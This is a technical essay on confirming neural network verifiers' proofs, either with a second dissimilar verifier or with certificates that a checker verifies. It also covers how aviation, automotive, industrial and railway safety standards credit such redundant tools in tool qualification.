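When the second verifier fails to confirm a proof, an engineer can change how it runs and try again. The simplest change is to allow more time. Competitions limit each query to 20 seconds on safeNLP, 100 on CIFAR-100 and 116 on ACAS Xu, but an engineer checking one product can allow hours. The extra time may help little if the number of cases grows exponentially. When König gave nnenum ten times as much memory, it settled few additional queries, because most of those that had run out of memory now ran out of time.

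Splitting the input region can help more. In the robust toy network, A scores ReLU(4x − 4) + 7 and B scores ReLU(2x + 4). Interval arithmetic couldn't prove that A wins for every x between −2 and 2. Cutting the region at x = 1.4 is enough:

- From −2 to 1.4, A scores at least 7 and B at most 6.8.
- From 1.4 to 2, A scores at least 8.6 and B at most 8.

Even this simple method can now confirm the proof. Splitting works best when the network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs gives 32 smaller queries, but doing the same for the 784 pixels of a digit image gives 2⁷⁸⁴. The proof also depends on the script that splits the region, because the second verifier would miss a counterexample in a gap between two pieces.

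A third option is to shrink the region. Interval arithmetic can prove the toy query without any splitting if x stays within 1.4 of zero instead of within 2. A proof for a large region also covers every smaller region inside it, so the first verifier doesn't have to run again. The engineer then has a verdict confirmed by both tools up to a distance of 1.4 and a proof from one tool up to 2.

This approach fails to confirm the edge of the region. A region 5% smaller would exclude every counterexample planted in *SoundnessBench*, so a second proof for the smaller region would not help detect a false proof for the full one.

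The engineer could also try several second verifiers and accept confirmation from any of them. This raises coverage, but it also makes it more likely that one of them repeats the first verifier's mistake and confirms a false proof.

The second verifier will leave some proofs unconfirmed. The engineer should report these separately as results from a single tool, especially since they tend to concern the harder queries.

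### Proofs that a small program can check

The engineer can have the first verifier record how it reached its verdict, instead of running another verifier on the same query. Marabou can write this record as a certificate, which a much simpler program then checks.

The certificate is a tree of case splits, and each leaf contains a list of multipliers that proves its case impossible. In the toy network's first case, x is at least 1 and A's margin is 2x − 1. If B caught up with A, two quantities would both have to be zero or more: 1 − 2x and x − 1. Multiply the first by 1, the second by 2, and add:

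(1 − 2x) + 2(x − 1) = −1.

A sum of non-negative quantities can't be −1, so B can't catch up in this case. In the other case, the quantities are 2x − 3 and 1 − x, and the same multipliers give −1. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may take a long search.

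In Marabou's certificates, each leaf has one multiplier for every equation that describes the network. The checker starts with the whole query and the limits on all its variables, then works through the tree:

1. At each split on a ReLU, it confirms that this ReLU belongs to the query.
2. It updates the limits for the two cases. If the ReLU is inactive, for example, its output must be 0.
3. At each leaf, it combines the equations using the multipliers and confirms that the limits make the result negative.

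The checker doesn't choose splits or solve optimisation problems, so it avoids most of the code in which a verifier's bugs might hide.

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic, and nobody had proved its code correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues describe a replacement in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could write the checker and prove it correct in the same system. Their main theorem is that if the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no counterexample. Part of the proof shows that the two sides of every split together cover all the possibilities. The checker also uses exact arithmetic, so the check has no rounding errors.

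Desmartin and colleagues tested it on two small networks, one with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and one with 32 that steers a robot. Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates.

| Average time per query | Collision network | Robot network |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Checking with Imandra took almost five times as long as finding the proof, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ check. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to exact arithmetic and partly to their use of simple lists, which faster data structures could replace. Half a minute per query is acceptable for a few hundred safety-critical queries.

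Coverage is a bigger problem. The evaluation left out 50 of Marabou's 506 certificates because they were 5 megabytes or larger. Marabou settled some other queries during preprocessing and wrote no certificate for them. The researchers also switched off some of its optimisations, because the checker can't yet handle the bounds those produce. The method currently supports only ReLU networks, and both test networks are smaller than the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs. Shrinking the certificates, as Isac and colleagues have done, could allow more of them to be checked.

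A certificate also covers only the verdicts of the tool that produced it. If α,β-CROWN proves a query that Marabou can't settle, Marabou can't produce a certificate for it. An engineer may therefore have neither a second verdict nor a checkable proof for many of the hardest queries that α,β-CROWN proves.

Certificates from faster tools would be useful. NeuralSAT's developers, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, have published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, which Ladner and colleagues cite as part of a growing body of research. Checkable proofs would especially help with NeuralSAT because it relies on a shared library, auto_LiRPA. If the checker could validate a proof without calling auto_LiRPA, an engineer would no longer have to trust that library's bounds, and NeuralSAT's high coverage would be much more valuable.

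### A checked proof or a second verdict?

A "holds" verdict from a second tool that shares no code with the first protects against different errors than a certificate that the Imandra checker has accepted. The table compares the two.

| Possible error | Second verdict | Checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the first verifier's search or bounds | remains only if the second tool also errs | ruled out for this query |
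| Rounding in the verifier's own calculation | remains if both tools round badly | ruled out |
| Verifier misreads the network file | remains only if both tools misread it | remains |
| Query names the wrong region or class | remains | remains |
| Rounding on the deployed device | remains | remains |

A checked proof protects much better against errors in the verifier's reasoning. An exact checker would have rejected any certificate for the queries on which Zombori and colleagues misled MIPVerify, because those queries have counterexamples and so no valid certificate exists. A checked proof also makes the probability calculations about joint errors unnecessary for this part of the argument, since the verifier's error rate doesn't matter if this particular proof is correct.

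A second verdict is better than a certificate at exposing translation errors, because the checker takes as given the equations that Marabou built from the network file. With the average-pooling bug, for example, the checker would reject the proof if the verifier's equations described the pooling layer correctly but its bounds used the wrong stride. If the equations themselves used the wrong stride, the checker would accept a correct proof about the wrong network. A second verifier with its own network reader could expose that mistake.

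An engineer can partly close this gap without a second verifier by running sample inputs through the original network with ONNX Runtime and checking that all the resulting neuron values satisfy the certificate's equations, apart from small rounding differences. A wrong stride would show up on almost any input. Unlike a second proof, this test is quick even for very hard queries, because it only requires running the network.

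## What credit do certification rules give for two dissimilar tools?

Before a neural network can be used in an airliner, its developer must persuade a certification authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the network is safe enough. If the evidence includes a verifier's verdicts, the authority will want a reason to trust the verifier. That reason is usually tool qualification, a documented demonstration that a tool does its job. Research tools rarely come with the necessary documents, so developers may hope to run two verifiers instead. Whether this works depends on how much certification credit the authority gives the pair, meaning which requirements it accepts as met because of the tools' results.

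### When a verifier needs qualification

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable way to comply with the regulations but not the only one. A developer who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

DO-178C gives software a level from A to E, depending on the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones, C for major ones and D for minor ones, while level E software has no effect on safety. Developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, summarises the three criteria that determine how rigorous the qualification has to be:

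- **Criterion 1** applies if the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the typical case.
- **Criterion 2** applies if the tool could miss an error and the developer also uses its results to skip or reduce some other work.
- **Criterion 3** applies if the tool could miss an error but replaces only the check that it automates.

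A neural network verifier can fall under criterion 2 or 3, depending on how the developer uses its verdicts. Suppose the developer has to show that small sensor errors don't change a network's advice. If the developer uses the "holds" verdicts only to show this, criterion 3 applies. If the developer also uses them to justify cancelling some simulator tests, criterion 2 applies.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), and the companion standard DO-330 sets out what each TQL requires.

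| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For TQL-5, the developer of the airborne software writes down what the tool must do and shows that it does this in the environment where they will use it. TQL-4 also requires evidence about how the tool was made, which normally only the tool's developers have.

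Even without that evidence, qualification is a burden for a research tool. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) considers what would be needed to qualify ESBMC, the verifier for ordinary software mentioned earlier. The requirements include a document of operational requirements, a verification plan, a process for resolving anomalies, and a system that ensures developers use the qualified version. Each release that changes what the tool can do may need requalification. α,β-CROWN has a new repository every year, and a developer who qualified two verifiers would have to keep up with both.

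### What DO-330 leaves open

Section 11.5 of DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an "alternative method for tool qualification". It doesn't specify which TQL two such tools would need, or whether they would need qualification at all.

FAQ D.7 in the same standard gives more detail on how to make two tools dissimilar when a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one. It lists two ways to avoid common-cause errors. Different people can develop the tools in separate projects, or the tools can use different technical approaches, much as one checks an algebraic solution by a second method. The list is not exhaustive. The two tools may come from the same organisation, so that alone would not rule out Vanderbilt's NNV and n2v, for example.

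The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, the two organisations behind these standards, discussed what credit dissimilar tools should earn. Its members couldn't agree, and the group withdrew the proposed paper. Frédéric Pothon of ACG Solutions then published his own analysis.

Pothon argues that section 11.5 is wrong to class the use of dissimilar tools as an alternative method. A developer who uses an alternative method first determines the TQL and then meets its objectives in an unusual way. Using two tools instead of one changes the development process, so the developer must reassess which tools need qualification and at what level. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017) later took the same position, but it does not give the resulting levels and is not official policy, so Pothon's proposed levels remain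 one expert's opinion.

### Pothon's answer for each kind of tool

Aircraft designers already get credit for redundancy. An item whose failure could be catastrophic normally needs development assurance level A. Under the aircraft systems standard ARP4754A, two independent items can sometimes be developed to level B instead if both would have to fail to cause the catastrophe. It would seem natural to extend this to tools by replacing one at TQL-1 with two at TQL-2.

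Pothon rejects the analogy because redundant items all fly on the aircraft, whereas developers use tools only to make the software. Most tool errors never reach the aircraft. For example, if a code generator crashes or writes code that won't compile, there is no software to install. The dangerous errors are those that no later step detects, which for a verifier are false "holds" verdicts.

Pothon's longest example is a code generator, which falls under criterion 1. The developer leaves it unqualified and checks its code with a second generator and a comparison program. At software level A, this replaces one tool at TQL-1 with a checking system at TQL-5. The saving is smaller than it looks because two matching versions of the code don't prove that either meets its requirements, and comparing them doesn't show whether the program runs fast enough or uses too much memory. Pothon reports that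 the approach has worked for simple output such as configuration files, but most code generated from design models also needs manual review.

For verification tools, Pothon proposes these levels:

| Use of the tool | Software level | One tool | Two dissimilar tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 2 | A or B | TQL-4 | both at TQL-5 |
| Criterion 2 | C or D | TQL-5 | one at TQL-5, the other unqualified |
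| Criterion 3 | any | TQL-5 | one at TQL-5, the other unqualified |

Only the first row contains a reduction. It could help a developer who wants to use a commercial tool but can't get the vendor's development records, a problem that also arises with research verifiers. However, FAQ D.7 warns that showing independent development may take more of these records than qualification normally does. A developer who chose two tools to avoid asking for records might have to ask for them anyway, unless the authority accepted different technical approaches as enough to show independence.

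The reduction also requires both tools to perform the same verification, so for neural networks it could apply only to queries that both verifiers prove. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT could have confirmed at most 80% of α,β-CROWN's proofs. For the rest, a developer of level A or B software would have to qualify α,β-CROWN at TQL-4 or keep the tests that the proofs were meant to replace.

In the other two rows, the second tool saves nothing. Qualification is meant to give at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces. Pothon reasons that an unqualified tool earns no credit if nobody verifies its output, and that adding more such tools doesn't help ("n x 0 = 0 for any n").

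This rule concerns credit, not the probability of an error. Pothon accepts that several unqualified tools may help find errors, and the probability models discussed earlier suggest that a second verifier usually helps. But an authority can't tell how much it helps when nobody has measured how often the two tools err together.

Pothon reports that, as an exception, authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified tools for simple, repetitive checks, such as comparing a file of new test results with a file of old ones. In theory, a file-comparison program needs qualification because it could miss a difference. But these programs are so widely used that qualification tests would probably find nothing new, and running two different ones may be a reasonable substitute. Neural network verifiers fit this exception poorly because they are complicated and have few users, and tests like those in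 *SoundnessBench* have found serious errors in them.

Pothon concludes that the benefits of dissimilar tools are "generally very low". The reduction under criterion 2 is probably the most useful, but few commercial tools fall under that criterion. A developer who wants to try it should explain why in the certification plan, include evidence that the tools are dissimilar, and submit both to the authority as early as possible.

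### Using the second tool differently

A second verifier can also help qualify the first. The developer runs both on a set of test queries and uses the second one's verdicts to check the first one's. This doesn't change the first tool's TQL, but it means the developer doesn't have to run both verifiers on every query throughout the project.

The second tool may not need qualification in this role. In a separate paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software says that when a tool is at TQL-1 to TQL-4, DO-330 requires qualification of any tool used to develop or verify it whose output nobody verifies. If the first verifier needs only TQL-5, Pothon thinks the second could remain unqualified, because complete requirements and representative tests matter more at that level than the software that runs the tests. The developer would still need to show that the two verifiers are dissimilar. Queries with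 known answers would be even better for testing the first verifier, since they don't depend on the second being right.

A proof checker may be more useful than either arrangement. Under DO-178C, a tool needs no qualification if someone verifies its output, and FAQ D.7 allows a qualified tool to do the verifying. A developer could therefore leave Marabou unqualified and qualify only the program that checks its certificates. Under criterion 3, that program would need TQL-5. The checker is much simpler than a verifier, so its requirements should be easier to write and test.

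However, the checker would have to cover everything for which the developer claims credit. The Imandra checker described earlier takes Marabou's equations as given, so the developer would need another way to show that they match the network file. Some of the people who built the checker also worked on Marabou, which makes it harder to claim that the two tools were developed separately. The tools differ more clearly in technical approach, because checking a certificate requires no search.

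### Which pairs of verifiers are dissimilar?

Pothon calls two tools dissimilar if their developers or users have taken measures to prevent them from making the same error on the same input. He also says that the tools can't share code components such as libraries, and that tools written in the same language might not qualify because they would use the same compiler or interpreter.

The tools must also be protected from each other, so that neither can change the other's output. This is easy to overlook with research software. If a developer installs two Python verifiers in one environment, the second installation may replace a library that the first verifier uses. Separate machines or containers avoid this.

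The known components of the verifiers are enough to apply Pothon's conditions to several pairs, although the developers haven't published everything.

| Pair | Result under Pothon's conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | fails | both use auto_LiRPA |
| NNV and CORA | fails | both use MATLAB and its built-in functions |
| α,β-CROWN and PyRAT | doubtful | both use Python, and some of PyRAT's libraries are unknown |
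| α,β-CROWN and Marabou | may pass | the developer would have to avoid Gurobi and Marabou's Python interface |
| α,β-CROWN and NNV | may pass | different languages and no known shared library |
| α,β-CROWN and CORA | may pass | different languages and no known shared library |
| NNV and nnenum | may pass | different languages and no known shared library |

Even the pairs that may pass could fail a literal reading of the rules. MATLAB and common builds of PyTorch both use Intel's Math Kernel Library for matrix arithmetic on Intel processors, and both use Nvidia's cuBLAS on Nvidia GPUs. α,β-CROWN and CORA may therefore run some of the same code if both use an Nvidia GPU. Running α,β-CROWN on a GPU and NNV on a CPU avoids this overlap, but the two would probably still share parts of an operating system.

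### The case for a looser test

Using dissimilar tools is meant to prevent both from making the same error, so a shared component matters only if it could plausibly cause both to return a false "holds" verdict. A ban on all shared code isn't needed for this purpose and would exclude almost every pair of programs.

This depends partly on what the component does. auto_LiRPA computes the bounds that a proof depends on, and a wrong bound can look normal. A fault in the Python interpreter would have to corrupt two different calculations so that both produced a false proof. Other users would probably notice it first, as they would a fault in MATLAB's arithmetic. Pothon accepts a similar argument for file-comparison programs, based on their widespread use. The methods in FAQ D.7 also concern how people develop the tools and how the tools work, and do not separately require different languages.

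Pothon's conditions can also be too lenient. An assessor who checked only languages and libraries would prefer to pair NNV with nnenum rather than CORA, even though NNV and nnenum both use the star-set method and share a developer.

There are good reasons not to loosen the test too far. Marabou returned false proofs for vision transformers when it relied on Gurobi, a widely used commercial product. The cause may have been Marabou's own code rather than Gurobi, but either way, using a popular component wasn't enough to make the verifier's results trustworthy. Low-level arithmetic libraries also deserve attention because they round numbers, and rounding can invalidate a proof even when the code has no ordinary bug.

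A reasonable compromise is to ban shared code that was written for neural network verification and require the developer to justify any other shared component. The developer would explain how an error in each one could lead to a false "holds" and give evidence that this is unlikely, such as results from running one of the tools with a different solver or arithmetic library. The pair NNV and CORA might pass this test, but NNV and nnenum would need a further argument about their common method. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would still fail. The result for α,β-CROWN and PyRAT would depend on PyRAT's unpublished components.

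### Cars, industrial equipment and railways

DO-330 is also meant for use outside aviation. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that each industry can define its own criteria for assigning a TQL, but the objectives for each level are the same everywhere. Other industries also have their own tool rules, and some are more favourable to redundancy.

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, bases tool qualification on two questions. Could an error in the tool introduce a fault into the product or leave one undetected? If so, how confident is the developer that something will prevent or detect the tool's error? High confidence gives tool confidence level TCL1, which requires no qualification. Medium confidence gives TCL2 and low confidence gives TCL3, both of which require it. The standard names redundant software tools as one way to detect errors.

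On this approach, a cross-check could remove the need to qualify either verifier. If an engineer accepts only confirmed verdicts and can justify high confidence that the two tools won't return a false "holds" on the same query, both tools could be classified as TCL1. This conflicts with Pothon's rule that unqualified tools earn no credit, no matter how many are used.

The high confidence is hard to justify. On the average-pooling queries in *SoundnessBench*, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT detected none of each other's ten errors. Before deciding on a confidence level, an assessor should also check that the engineer doesn't count a timeout as agreement.

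IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides software development tools into three classes. A neural network verifier used to check a design belongs to class T2, which covers tools that could fail to reveal a defect but can't put one into the running software. The user has to assess how such a tool could fail and take suitable measures against those failures. One example in the standard is using diverse tools for the same purpose. This closely matches a cross-check, but there is no rule for how much other evidence the second tool can replace.

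The railway software standard EN 50128 and its 2023 successor, EN 50716, use the same three classes. EN 50128 accepts diverse redundant code as one kind of evidence for class T3 tools, whose output can directly affect the running program. For example, two compilers could translate the same program, and the system could compare the two versions' results at run time. This evidence doesn't transfer directly to verifiers, because they produce no code to run. For a T2 tool, a railway developer could still propose a cross-check as a measure against false "holds" verdicts and let the assessor judge it.

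| Rules | Does redundancy between tools count? | Could two unqualified verifiers be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330, as Pothon reads them | yes, under criterion 2 at levels A and B | no, apart from exceptions for simple tools |
| ISO 26262-8 | yes, as a way to detect tool errors | yes, if the developer can justify high confidence in detection |
| IEC 61508 | yes, as a measure against tool failures | possibly, depending on the assessment |
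| EN 50128 | yes, for code produced by T3 tools | possibly, but the provision for redundant code doesn't cover verifiers |

### Standards for machine learning

DO-178C was written for software that people design from requirements, and a trained network's weights can't be traced to requirements in the usual way. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is therefore preparing a separate aviation standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

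The new standard's first edition would leave little room for the reduction that Pothon proposes. According to the committee's presentation, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it is limited to supervised learning and to development assurance level C or lower. At level C, a criterion 2 tool already needs only TQL-5, so a second verifier can't lower the TQL further if the new standard keeps DO-178C's tool criteria. The presentation describes a draft that could still change, and it doesn't discuss tool qualification or multiple verifiers.

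Higher levels may become relevant later. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), of the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, suggests that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be used up to level A, with formal methods as one way to support the claim that they have no unintended behaviour. Cofer lists α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet as available tools but doesn't propose comparing their verdicts.

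Cofer's slides also show that the aviation committee and verification researchers use "robustness" differently, which could cause confusion. Researchers usually mean that small changes around a network's training inputs don't greatly change its output, which the committee calls "stability". The committee uses "robustness" for behaviour near the limits of the conditions in which the network is meant to operate. A developer must therefore check which property an objective concerns before offering a verifier's "holds" as evidence for it.

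EASA and Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could support such objectives in the ForMuLA project. EASA reports that the project identified some of these methods as efficient ways to meet objectives in its machine learning guidance. But EASA also says in its summary of the April 2023 report that the report recommends no specific methods or tools, so it can't be treated as endorsing any particular pair of verifiers.

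In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third version of its concept paper on AI for comment. The announced additions cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, but not redundancy between verification tools. EASA has also begun to write binding rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first proposal appeared in November 2025 and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. As of September 2026, EASA had not responded to the public comments. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

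Outside aviation, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is not a tool qualification standard, so it has no equivalent of a TQL that a second verifier could reduce. ISO 22440, a draft standard on functional safety and AI, may be more relevant to tools. It has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to a presentation by ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. The appendix may not apply to verifiers such as Marabou, which analyse neural networks but are themselves ordinary software.

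### Are there any precedents?

No certification project seems to have published an argument for credit based on two neural network verifiers. The closest examples use either one verifier or a different kind of redundancy.

Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with Marabou. The analysis showed that the aircraft always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction if they were less than 2,750 metres apart, but it also found a case in which the aircraft didn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The engineers could replay that case, but the first result was a "holds" verdict, and Cofer mentions no second verifier that confirmed it.

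*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) is a case study of a system designed for assurance level C that detects and reads airport signs. The system runs two networks with different architectures, training software and data, and a monitor compares their outputs. This protects against some errors in the networks, so it resembles the redundancy between aircraft items that earns credit under ARP4754A. Using two networks doesn't make a verifier more reliable, though, and if the developers checked both with the same faulty verifier, they could get a false proof for each.

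The ForMuLA project's example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, and Cofer notes that the same use case became a VNN-COMP benchmark. Several verifiers have therefore been run on it, but in a competition rather than as evidence for certification. With no published precedent, a developer who wanted credit for a cross-check would have to negotiate it with the certification authority.
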